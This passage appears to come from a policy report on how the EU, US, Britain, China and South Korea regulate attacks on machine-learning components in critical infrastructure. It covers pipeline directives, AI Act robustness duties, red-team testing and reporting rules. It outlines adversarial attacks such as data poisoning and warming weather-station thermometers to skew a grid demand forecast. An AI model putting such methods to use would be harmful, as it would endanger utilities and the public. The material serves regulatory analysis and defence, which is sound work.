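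A management-based rule requires the company to look for hazards, so its staff should find published research on a new attack at their next review. Whether the rule covers an attack nobody foresaw depends largely on its wording. Dempsey quotes a US rule that requires financial firms to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and a company could argue that this excludes an unforeseen attack. That argument weakens once researchers publish the attack, as they did in 2009 for attacks that feed false data to power grids. Even then, a regulator can more easily penalise a company for having no plan than for a sincere plan that missed something.

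Agencies can publish voluntary guidance without the consultation that binding rules require. Coglianese and Lazer's model helps to explain when companies will act without being forced to. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the company's net gain from carrying out its plan, and *E*(*M*) the gain it expects beforehand. The company will plan and follow through voluntarily if:

*E*(*M*) − *C* > 0 and *M* > 0

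The company will not pay $100,000 for a study of the leak detector if it expects to gain only $60,000 from acting on it. People living near the pipeline might gain $500,000, but the company doesn't count that. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably one where the government has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

### A law as a detector

Like a narrow signature rule, a narrow law seldom burdens harmless activity but misses dangers its drafters did not know about. Legal scholars call this error underinclusion. A broad precautionary law, such as a ban on any AI that could affect a pipeline's pressure, covers more dangers but also stops many harmless uses, an error they call overinclusion.

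*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on rules for new technologies, traces both errors to proxies. These are the stand-in terms that drafters use when a law's real purpose is hard to define or check. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. It forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. The paper calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the law's purpose.

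A rule's wording can cover too little or too much. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would come down before completing a full circuit, so it did not count as being in orbit. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was too broad. It technically covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the state had to repeal it and write another.

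A good proxy can also become unreliable as technology changes. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit to 85 billion, but by then buyers could exceed any limit by linking ordinary computers together.

A list of required security measures is also only a proxy for how hard a system is to attack. A deadline for installing patches, for example, works reasonably well as a proxy when a supplier can patch the flaw. But suppliers can't patch away a model's weakness to adversarial examples, so a company could meet every deadline and its system would be just as easy to attack with them.

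Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a way to calculate how cautious a regulator should be. The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator has a score that summarises imperfect evidence of harm, and restricts a technology if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless technologies and on *d* for harmful ones. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

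*x*\* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) ln[(*p*₀ × *B*) / (*p*₁ × *A*)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability that a technology is harmless, *p*₁ is the probability that it is harmful, *B* is the extra loss from wrongly blocking a harmless one, and *A* is the extra loss from wrongly allowing a harmful one. A larger *d* means the evidence better separates harmless technologies from harmful ones. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical regulator who believes one in ten proposed uses of AI in pipelines is harmful.

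| Cost of wrongly allowing, as a multiple of wrongly blocking | Quality of evidence (*d*) | Harmful uses blocked | Harmless uses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 90 | 1 | 99.7% | 96% |
| 90 | 3 | 98.8% | 23% |

When the evidence is poor and a mistake could do great harm, blocking almost everything minimizes the loss. With better evidence, the regulator can permit most harmless uses and still stop nearly all the harmful ones. Between these extremes, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited size and length. A pipeline company might test its leak detector on one short section of pipe, which would produce evidence and limit the damage from a mistake.

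Kaivanto also counts any harm the precaution itself causes. A ban on learned leak detectors would protect the public from attacks on those detectors, but operators would lose a tool for finding ordinary leaks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In Kaivanto's model, a technology is either harmful or harmless, whatever threshold the regulator chooses. But attackers can read a published law and look for what it leaves out, as Soviet planners did with the treaty. A law that would have stopped most of last year's attacks may therefore be less effective next year.

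The comparison also fails because a detector only sorts events, while a law can change the equipment and how people run it. A rule that every station must have a manual valve, and that staff must practise closing it, is narrow and easy to check, yet it helps whatever the cause of a failure. Conversely, a duty to take "appropriate" security measures covers every attack in theory, but an operator who has never heard of adversarial examples will do nothing about them.

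People also have to interpret a law. An inspector can overlook a harmless breach, and a court can read an unclear term in light of the law's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* therefore recommends stating the purpose in the text, reviewing rules often and updating them quickly, although it acknowledges there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. Interpretation also has limits. A 1992 US law on digital music recorders excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When a case about an early MP3 player reached court, the judges followed the text, though they recognised that this would make the law largely useless.

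### The best case for each style

Prescriptive rules are easy to check and require little expertise. A small water utility may have no security specialist, but its manager can follow an instruction to take controllers off the internet and replace default passwords. Such a rule, written years earlier, would have blocked the route attackers used in 2023 and July 2026, so simple rules can stop some attacks that their drafters did not foresee.

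Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, prefers specific rules for water because the sector changes slowly and its utilities are similar. He also says a chief information security officer told him that people in that job want specific rules even when their companies don't, because it is harder to blame them afterwards if they complied. His argument about water is less convincing for machine-learning components, since two utilities with identical pumps may use quite different models.

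Outcome-based rules give operators the most room to adapt. A pipeline company that found a simple physical check worked better than its security software could switch without asking for permission. It also couldn't excuse a failure by pointing to a completed checklist. However, companies may learn to pass the test without achieving the result. Dempsey gives the example of Volkswagen, which designed a device to defeat emissions tests.

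Management-based rules use knowledge that operators have and regulators lack, such as which model receives data from which sensor, but they depend on companies taking the planning seriously. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main tool for environmental protection. Security may be different, but a utility could also write an excellent plan and then not follow it.

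Voluntary guidance is most useful soon after researchers discover an attack, when nobody knows which defence works. An agency can recommend a promising measure that it could not yet justify imposing on everyone.

### From measures to outcomes in the US pipeline directives

In July 2021 TSA, which regulates pipeline security, issued a second, much more specific directive. Operators had to reset every password in their office systems by 25 August and every password in their operational technology by 23 November. They had 15 days to install patches for critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 30 days for all others.

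Operators objected that they could not meet these requirements in working pipelines, where a patch can disrupt the equipment it is meant to protect. According to SecurityWeek, so many asked for workarounds or more time that they overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team. A year later, TSA replaced the directive with "performance-based – rather than prescriptive – measures" (TSA, 2022). Dempsey compares the two versions.

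| Subject | 2021 directive | 2022 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset all by fixed dates | Follow the company's own schedule, with other protection where it does not reset them |
| Patches | Install by fixed deadlines | Follow the company's own timetable, based on risk |
| Malware | Scan every week | Monitor continuously |
| Unapproved programs | Use an allowlist | Block unauthorised code by any suitable method |

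The last change may have weakened protection against new attacks. Under the 2022 version a company could keep its allowlist, but it could also propose software that mainly recognises known malware.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) shows how an operator could respond to a new attack under the revised approach. The company writes a security plan, TSA approves it, and inspectors check the company against it. If the company finds a measure doesn't work, it can change its defences first and request approval up to 50 days after the change takes effect. A change intended to last less than 45 days doesn't require an amendment. In the leak example, the company could start checking its readings against an independent pressure gauge that afternoon.

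The directive is less helpful for detecting the attack. Operators must block traffic to and from internet addresses known or suspected to be malicious, and audit unusual communications between OT and outside systems. False readings from a compromised sensor on its normal connection would pass both checks. Still, the directive's definition of a critical system includes any data whose compromise could disrupt operations, which seems to cover the leak detector's inputs. The directive also requires operators to have a way to isolate control systems when a problem in the office network threatens them, and that protection does not depend on how the intruder got in.

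The operator remains responsible for complying with its plan even if it hires an outside security company to carry it out. But if an attack succeeded even though the operator had followed its TSA-approved plan, that alone would probably not count as a violation. The plan becomes the rule and, like any other rule, is written in advance, though the operator can change it faster than a regulator could change a national rule.

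TSA has kept this approach. A newer version of the directive took effect in May 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), and TSA (2026) still described the approved plan as mandatory in January.

### Can a regulator measure security?

Dempsey argues that the 2022 directive was mostly management-based, although TSA called it performance-based. In his view, a rule is performance-based only if the regulator can specify, measure and enforce a result. The US standard for child-resistant medicine caps qualifies because it requires that at least 85 per cent of a group of 200 young children fail to open the cap within five minutes. Nobody would require a pipeline to keep out 85 per cent of attackers, and there is no standard group of attackers to test a pipeline against.

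Inspectors can therefore confirm that a company has a policy on access or patching without learning whether the policy works. Dempsey worries that the label "performance-based" makes people think regulators are holding companies to results, when nobody has measured those results. He recommends combining styles of regulation, as the rules on corrosion, pressure and digging do.

Healey agrees that security is very hard to measure, but considers recovery time an exception. In 2003, US financial regulators told the most important clearing and settlement firms to aim to recover within two hours of a disruption. A water regulator could set a similar limit for restoring safe pressure, which would apply equally to known and new attacks. The plant in Braham, which restarted in about 90 minutes, would have met a two-hour limit. Such a limit would not address an attack that leaves the service running,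 such as a false forecast that raises costs for months. By 2020, the financial regulators had also become less strict and were asking boards to set their own tolerance for disruption.

Healey's other example, TSA's 2021 patching deadlines, is less persuasive. He calls them some of the most performance-based cyber rules ever written because they were specific and measurable. But he defines performance-based rules by the outcome that ultimately concerns the regulator, and a patch is only a step towards that outcome. Dempsey's objection therefore holds for preventing attacks, but much less for recovering from them.

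### Tests that do not name the attack

A regulator can obtain some of the missing measurements by requiring companies to hire people to attack their systems. In threat-led testing, specialists first study who might attack the company and how. A hired "red team" then tries to reach agreed goals on the company's live systems, and only a few of the company's staff know it is a test. The European Central Bank published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo them, normally at least once every three years.

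The law can require a test of whether outsiders can make the leak detector miss a leak, without naming the attacks that testers must try. Testers can then adopt new methods as attackers invent them, without waiting for anyone to amend the law. The duty to test is management-based, but the result gives the regulator some evidence about performance.

TSA's directive has a looser testing requirement. Operators' assessments must include methods such as penetration tests of office systems and red-team exercises. Operators must assess at least a third of their security measures each year and all of them within three years. A weakness that appears in a measure just after its assessment could therefore remain for almost three years before the next one.

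A red team can also miss weaknesses. If each test has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, three independent tests will all miss it about 34 per cent of the time. Testers who base their plans on known attackers may repeat known methods, and a team without machine-learning skills will probably steal a password instead of manipulating a model. The regulator could require one goal to involve the model's inputs, but it would then be specifying a kind of attack after all.

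Live testing is also riskier in a pipeline than in a bank, because a mistake could release gas. An operator can test a copy of the system or disconnect the valves first, but staff may then behave differently than in a real attack. Cost is another obstacle, especially for small utilities. If many of them use the same supplier's model, a regulator could arrange one thorough test of it and share the results, leaving each utility to test its own sensors and staff.

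## What do the main regimes require today?

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with attacks on learned components than any other current or forthcoming rules in the four largest regimes. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples, but its duties for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. American, British and Chinese rules for infrastructure mostly protect the operator's computers and networks, and treat a model like any other software. All four regimes combine several styles of regulation.

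### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model in a power company's control room is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

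Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A model that shuts a pump down when it detects a dangerous surge would fit this description, but one that schedules the same pump to run when electricity is cheap probably would not, even if the utility relies on that model every day.

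The Act's binding definition is wider than the recital. As adopted, Article 3 also counts any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. A learned traffic-signal controller is hard to classify. It doesn't fit the recital well because the junction needs it to work as designed, but its failure could cause a crash. If separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights, as it does in many signals, the supplier has a better argument that the learned controller is not a safety component.

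A supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision, but Article 6 requires the supplier to document that assessment. An assistant that summarises inspection reports might qualify on that ground, although flawed material can still lead a person to a bad decision, as the forged-notice scenario showed.

Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A learned detector that only looks for intruders in a water plant is therefore exempt from the Act's robustness requirements, even though researchers have repeatedly hidden attacks from such detectors. If the detector also warns staff about burst pipes or dangerous pressure, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity, and its supplier may not be able to rely on the exclusion. The exclusion makes security tools easier to sell and update,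 but it leaves their robustness to other laws and to the buyer.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", suppliers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

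- poisoning of the training data, or of ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

The list isn't exhaustive, because the general duty to resist outsiders also covers methods that aren't on it. But the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate under attack or specify how large a change a model must withstand. A supplier could test a pressure monitor against readings shifted by 1 per cent and declare the result appropriate, even if an attacker could shift them by 3 per cent.

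Article 9 requires suppliers to have a risk-management system that covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which should include published attacks. They must also test the AI system against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which would help an investigator trace a bad output to a false input.

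Suppliers of infrastructure systems under Annex III normally check their own compliance. Article 43 doesn't require an outside assessor, so the quality of the adversarial tests depends heavily on the supplier until a regulator asks for the evidence. The Act calls the supplier a provider and the organisation using the system a deployer. A utility that develops a high-risk model and puts it into service for its own use becomes the provider and takes on these duties.

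### Delayed duties and unfinished standards

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as some pressure equipment, has until 2 August 2028. The Act largely exempts systems already in service by those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so operators may still own models that don't meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

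Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of robustness" into requirements engineers can test. Once the European Commission publishes a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission did this for the first AI Act standard on 19 October 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). That standard supports Article 17, on quality-management systems. It can help a company decide who approves a model and how staff record changes, but it doesn't specify how much manipulation the model must withstand.

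No standard for Article 15 had this status at that date, since the Commission had only just listed its first standard. Providers can still use international standards and published research, but two providers could test similar models in very different ways and both claim to comply. A provider that uses the tests Tjhay and colleagues proposed for grid agents, for example, gets no presumption of compliance.

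The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements, already applies in part. Its reporting duties were in force by September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. An adversarial weakness in an industrial controller's built-in model might count as a vulnerability, though lawmakers mainly had conventional flaws in mind. Most of the law's design requirements apply from December 2027.

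### Two EU reporting systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include incidents in which the AI system directly or indirectly causes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of infrastructure. Providers have two days to report such a disruption after becoming aware of it, compared with ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

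"Irreversible" is a high bar, because operators eventually restore power after most cuts. A six-hour blackout might not qualify as an irreversible disruption, although it could still be reportable if it seriously harmed a person, property or the environment. Some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws also have to report fewer kinds of incident under Article 73. The article will matter little for infrastructure until December 2027, when the rules that class systems as high-risk start to apply.

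For now, operators mainly have to follow the second Network and Information Security Directive, known as NIS2. It generally covers medium-sized and larger organisations in energy, transport, drinking water and wastewater. Article 21 requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They must cover ten listed areas, including incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, access control and ways to assess whether the measures work. Managers must approve and oversee the measures. National authorities can fine the most important operators, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

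The duty in NIS2 covers the network and information systems an operator uses to provide its services, including forecasting software, even if that software doesn't count as a safety component. NIS2 does not mention adversarial examples, so an operator that doesn't know the research on false weather data could leave such attacks out of its risk analysis.

Operators must report an incident if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The definition of an incident covers compromised data as well as broken services, and it doesn't require an intruder to have logged in.

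NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but member states have moved at very different speeds. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers an estimated 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, according to The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Its reporting thresholds differ by sector. Digital services can have to report an incident after 20 or 30 minutes of unavailability, or when a suspected malicious act compromises data. Ministries set the thresholds for other sectors. Ireland's government approved publication of its bill only in 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*. Two utilities using the same model could therefore face different duties after the same attack.

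### The United States

American requirements depend on the sector, and the strictest apply to the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They generally cover equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and leave out most of the local network that delivers power to homes.

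A computer normally comes under the full CIP requirements if its loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A breaker controller is more likely to meet this test than a forecasting model. If someone falsifies tomorrow's demand forecast at noon today, staff have hours to notice before the error affects supply. A forecasting model is more likely to be covered if it updates every five minutes and directly changes power stations' output. Operators classify covered systems as high, medium or low impact, and the requirements vary by category.

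Some CIP requirements are very specific. For higher-impact systems, operators must check for security patches at least every 35 days, then within another 35 days install each relevant patch or plan another way to reduce the risk. They must also assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. For high-impact systems, they must also carry out an active assessment every three years, if possible in a test environment that resembles the real one. These assessments focus on things like open ports, user accounts and configuration, so an operator could pass without ever feeding a model a false reading.

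CIP-015 is closer to the anomaly detectors described earlier. FERC approved it in June 2025, after finding that the existing standards focused on the edge of a protected network and could leave an intruder already inside undetected. Operators must collect data on internal traffic, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it. The standard doesn't require machine learning or a particular detection method. Operators have until October 2028 to comply for control centres and other high-impact systems, and until October 2030 for the remaining medium-impact systems it covers. FERC also told NERC to extend monitoring to certain access-control systems outside the protected network.

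This monitoring would help against an intruder who moves between computers or sends unusual commands, but much less against false weather data that arrives on a normal connection.

NERC also has standards that require specific results. BAL-001 limits how far supply and demand in a control area may drift apart, and allows no more than 30 consecutive minutes beyond a limit tied to the grid's frequency. These limits apply whether a storm, a careless forecaster or an attacker caused the imbalance. Other NERC standards require reserves against the loss of a large power station. None of these standards mentions AI, but together they may do more to limit the effects of a false forecast than any CIP standard.

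Water rules are looser. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to electronic and automated systems, and prepare emergency plans. They must review both every five years. Utilities certify this work to the Environmental Protection Agency, but the law sets no minimum cyber defence that would have kept the July 2026 attackers out. Local traffic signals have no national equivalent of the CIP standards, so cities rely mainly on their own purchasing requirements and state law. Pipelines have the TSA directives described in the previous section.

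The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 is meant to provide a common reporting system. It would require covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Neither duty applies until a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

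Grid operators already have other reporting duties. Under CIP-008, they must report a qualifying compromise within one hour of identifying it. The Department of Energy's form DOE-417 also has triggers based on an event's effects. A company that deliberately disconnects 100 MW or more of customer demand in an emergency must report it within an hour, whether or not it suspects an attack.

Most federal advice on learned components is voluntary. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in OT. NIST offers a general AI risk framework and the catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. In December 2025 it also issued a preliminary draft on applying its cybersecurity framework to AI. A utility that wanted to test a forecast against false inputs would find more help in these documents than in the binding rules, but it would face no penalty for ignoring them unless a contract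 or a state regulator required it to follow them.

### Britain

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, a factsheet updated in June 2026, describes the regime as based on risk and covering all hazards, including hacking, equipment failure and human error. The systems in scope include control systems and the digital data they use, so a water company's quality monitors and pump controls are covered as well as its billing.

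The thresholds leave out smaller operators. Water companies are covered if they supply at least 200,000 people. Road authorities are covered only if traffic on their roads exceeds 50 billion miles a year, which excludes the councils that run many of the country's traffic signals. Wastewater is not on the list of regulated sectors and gets only general guidance, whereas NIS2 covers it.

Twelve regulators oversee the regime. Many of them use the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) Cyber Assessment Framework to judge whether an operator's measures are good enough. The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events and minimising the impact of incidents. Each objective has outcomes that an operator should achieve, with indicators to help an assessor decide whether it has achieved them fully, partly or not at all. The indicators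 are meant to guide expert judgement, not serve as a checklist.

Suppose a water company uses a machine-learning detector to monitor its pumps. An assessor could ask how staff would notice if the detector stopped working, and the framework lets the company choose its safeguard, such as a separate pressure gauge, daily manual checks or a second detector. Version 4.0, published in 2025, gives more attention to AI-related risks but sets no pass mark for how a model performs under attack. By Dempsey's test, much of the framework is management-based despite its use of the word "outcome", because the assessor checks whether capabilities exist and doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. The objective on minimising impact is closer to a real outcome, since an operator can time how long it takes to restore supply.

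Current regulations require operators to report, within 72 hours, any incident that significantly affects the continuity of their service, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Operators may not have to report an intruder who has taken over a control system but hasn't yet disrupted anything.

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill would extend reporting to incidents that could have a significant impact, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It would raise the maximum fine for serious breaches to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It would also extend the rules to data centres, companies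 that manage other organisations' IT and large "load controllers", which adjust the electricity use of smart appliances. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* puts the threshold for load controllers at 300 MW. Including them is useful because someone who misled a load controller's model could shift a lot of demand at once.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the Bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, though the government still planned to pass it. If it passes, the government plans to bring the new reporting duties into force later, through secondary legislation after a consultation. Powers to update the regime would start on the day the Bill becomes law, so ministers could later add security requirements for learned components without a new Act.

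AI was a late addition to the Bill. On 12 October 2026, the government announced AI measures that included exploring changes to the Bill to protect hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer. A week later, it tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

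The resulting clause seems narrow. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller objects that near misses would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. He works for a company with an interest in stricter monitoring, but the gap is real for the attacks in this report. A demand forecasting system that receives false weather data is still working as its developers built it to, so nobody has lost control of it.

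Britain also plans a much more prescriptive rule that would ban operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The government announced the ban on 3 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, but it still needs legislation. It might make utilities less attractive to criminals, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who wants to cause a blackout rather than get money.

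### China and South Korea

China's regime gives the state a larger role in deciding what to protect. Under regulations in force since September 2021, government departments responsible for sectors such as energy, transport and water identify critical information infrastructure, which means networks and systems whose failure or data loss could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The departments then notify the operators, who must set up a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of key staff, and test and assess their security at least once a year. Operators must give preference to secure and trustworthy products, and the government must review any purchase that could affect national security.

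Under this framework, China grades information systems into five levels according to the harm their failure could cause. National standards list the controls for each level, with additional ones for industrial control systems. The electricity sector has stricter rules. Power companies must divide their systems into zones and put a certified one-way device between the production control zone and the management zone. The device is similar to the one-way link in the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, but it is compulsory in China. It would probably not stop a false weather file sent in place of one the forecasting system was due to receive.

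China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, develop ethical standards and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require utilities to test models against adversarial examples. The higher penalties may matter more to operators, because they add a financial reason to prevent serious failures as well as implement the required controls. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for violations with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main function.

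Under measures that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report incidents graded as relatively serious or worse within one hour. The grade depends on factors such as how long service was interrupted, how many people were affected and how much money was lost. The definition of an incident covers human causes, technical faults and natural disasters as well as attacks, so an operator doesn't need to prove that someone broke in. However, a false forecast that causes no significant harm would probably fall below the reporting threshold.

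South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach but less strict. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy supply and drinking-water production. Businesses must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records. The law doesn't set a test for adversarial examples. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A utility deciding how much to spend on testing would probably give more weight to its own possible losses than to the fine.

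### How each regime mixes styles

The table gives one example of each style from each of the four main regimes. Some fit imperfectly, such as a harmonised standard, which is voluntary in law but may become hard to avoid if buyers and regulators expect it.

| Regime | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Management-based | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Reporting deadlines in NIS2 | Article 15's appropriate level of robustness | Risk analysis under NIS2 | Harmonised standards |
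| United States | Patch checks every 35 days | Limit on grid imbalance | Water utilities' risk assessments | NIST and CISA guidance |
| Britain | Planned ban on ransom payments | Recovery outcomes in the assessment framework | Duty to manage risks under the NIS Regulations | NCSC guidance and the government's AI code of practice |
| China | One-way devices in power companies | Higher fines when infrastructure loses its main function | Annual security assessments | Some recommended technical standards |

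Countries mix methods, so labelling a whole country "prescriptive" or "outcome-based" is misleading. An American grid operator faces tighter patching rules than a British one, but must also keep the final result within a numerical limit. The labels also hide large differences between sectors. A small American waterworks has almost none of the duties that apply to a large American control centre.

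### One false forecast under four regimes

Suppose a utility expects 8,000 MW of demand tomorrow evening. Its machine-learning forecast uses temperatures from an outside weather service, which collects them from public stations. On a cold day, someone warms several of the stations' thermometers with small heaters. The service still receives genuine messages from the stations' instruments, but the forecast falls by 5 per cent, to 7,600 MW. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a computer. The shift is smaller than the forecast errors that Chen and colleagues produced in their simulations.

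The table assumes a large utility and a day-ahead forecast that staff use to schedule power stations. None of these laws mentions this case, so the table gives the most likely reading of each regime.

| Regime | Is the model covered? | Must it have been tested for this? | Must the event be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | By NIS2, as part of the utility's systems. Probably not as high-risk AI, because scheduling is not a safety function | No specific test. If the model were high-risk, Article 15 would require measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate" from December 2027 | Under NIS2, if it caused or could cause severe disruption or loss. Probably not under the AI Act |
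| United States | Probably not by the CIP standards, because the effect takes more than 15 minutes | No. Guidance recommends checking AI outputs but is voluntary | Not as a CIP incident. Yes on form DOE-417 if the utility has to disconnect 100 MW or more |
| Britain | Yes, if the essential service relies on it | No specific test. An assessor may ask how the utility manages the risk | Now, only if supply is significantly disrupted. Under the Bill, also if it could have been |
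| China | Yes, if it belongs to designated critical infrastructure, and otherwise under the general grading scheme | No specific test, though designated operators must assess their security every year | If the harm reaches the reporting grade. A small error probably would not |

The duty to report depends heavily on how much spare capacity the utility has. With reserves equal to 3 per cent of the forecast, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, it would have 228 MW to cover a 400 MW error. If it couldn't buy or generate the other 172 MW in time, it would have to disconnect customers. An American utility would then have an hour to fill in form DOE-417, even if it thought the error was an ordinary forecasting mistake. With 500 MW in reserve, nobody would lose power, and the same attack would probably leave no official record in the United States or China. In Britain, the current rules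 wouldn't require the utility to report it.

NIS2 and the British Bill have stronger reporting rules because they include incidents that could have caused serious harm. But staff can only report an incident they recognise, and a 5 per cent error on a cold day may look like bad luck. None of the four regimes specifically requires a utility to compare its weather data with a second source.

The European answer could change if the utility used the same forecast to disconnect equipment automatically before a dangerous overload. The case for treating the forecast as a safety component would then be much stronger. If it were one, the provider would have to consider adversarial inputs, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A utility that added this function to a scheduling tool might not notice that the tool's legal category had changed, or that it had become the provider itself by changing the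 tool's purpose.

Regulating the weather service might not address this kind of attack. NIS2 requires utilities to consider the security of their direct suppliers, and the British Bill would let regulators designate critical ones. Travers Smith note that the government's examples include companies that supply chemicals to water companies, so a weather service that most of the country's utilities depend on could qualify. But its duties would mainly concern its own network and information systems, which in this case correctly recorded the temperature of a heated thermometer.

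## Does the style of regulation change how well systems withstand attack?

There is little direct evidence that one style of regulation keeps power or water flowing better than another during an attack. The closest comparison concerns thefts of consumer data, and it favours a mix of styles. In interviews, people who work with the US grid's security rules say the rules raised a low standard, but many complain that proving compliance takes staff away from security work.

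### What a fair test would need

To test whether a rule helps systems withstand attack, a researcher would have to compare similar operators under different rules, find out which ones attackers had targeted, and measure how much service each one lost.

Governments tend to regulate the most important operators first, and attackers may prefer the same targets. Regulated utilities could therefore suffer more attacks than unregulated ones even if the rules work. A common remedy is to compare how much each group changes:

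effect = (*R*₂ − *R*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁)

Suppose that after a rule takes effect, the yearly number of serious disruptions per 100 utilities falls from 10 to 8 among regulated utilities and rises from 6 to 9 among unregulated ones. The rule's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −2 − 3 = −5, or five fewer disruptions per 100 utilities a year. Someone who compared only the final figures, 8 and 9, would think the rule had prevented just one. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

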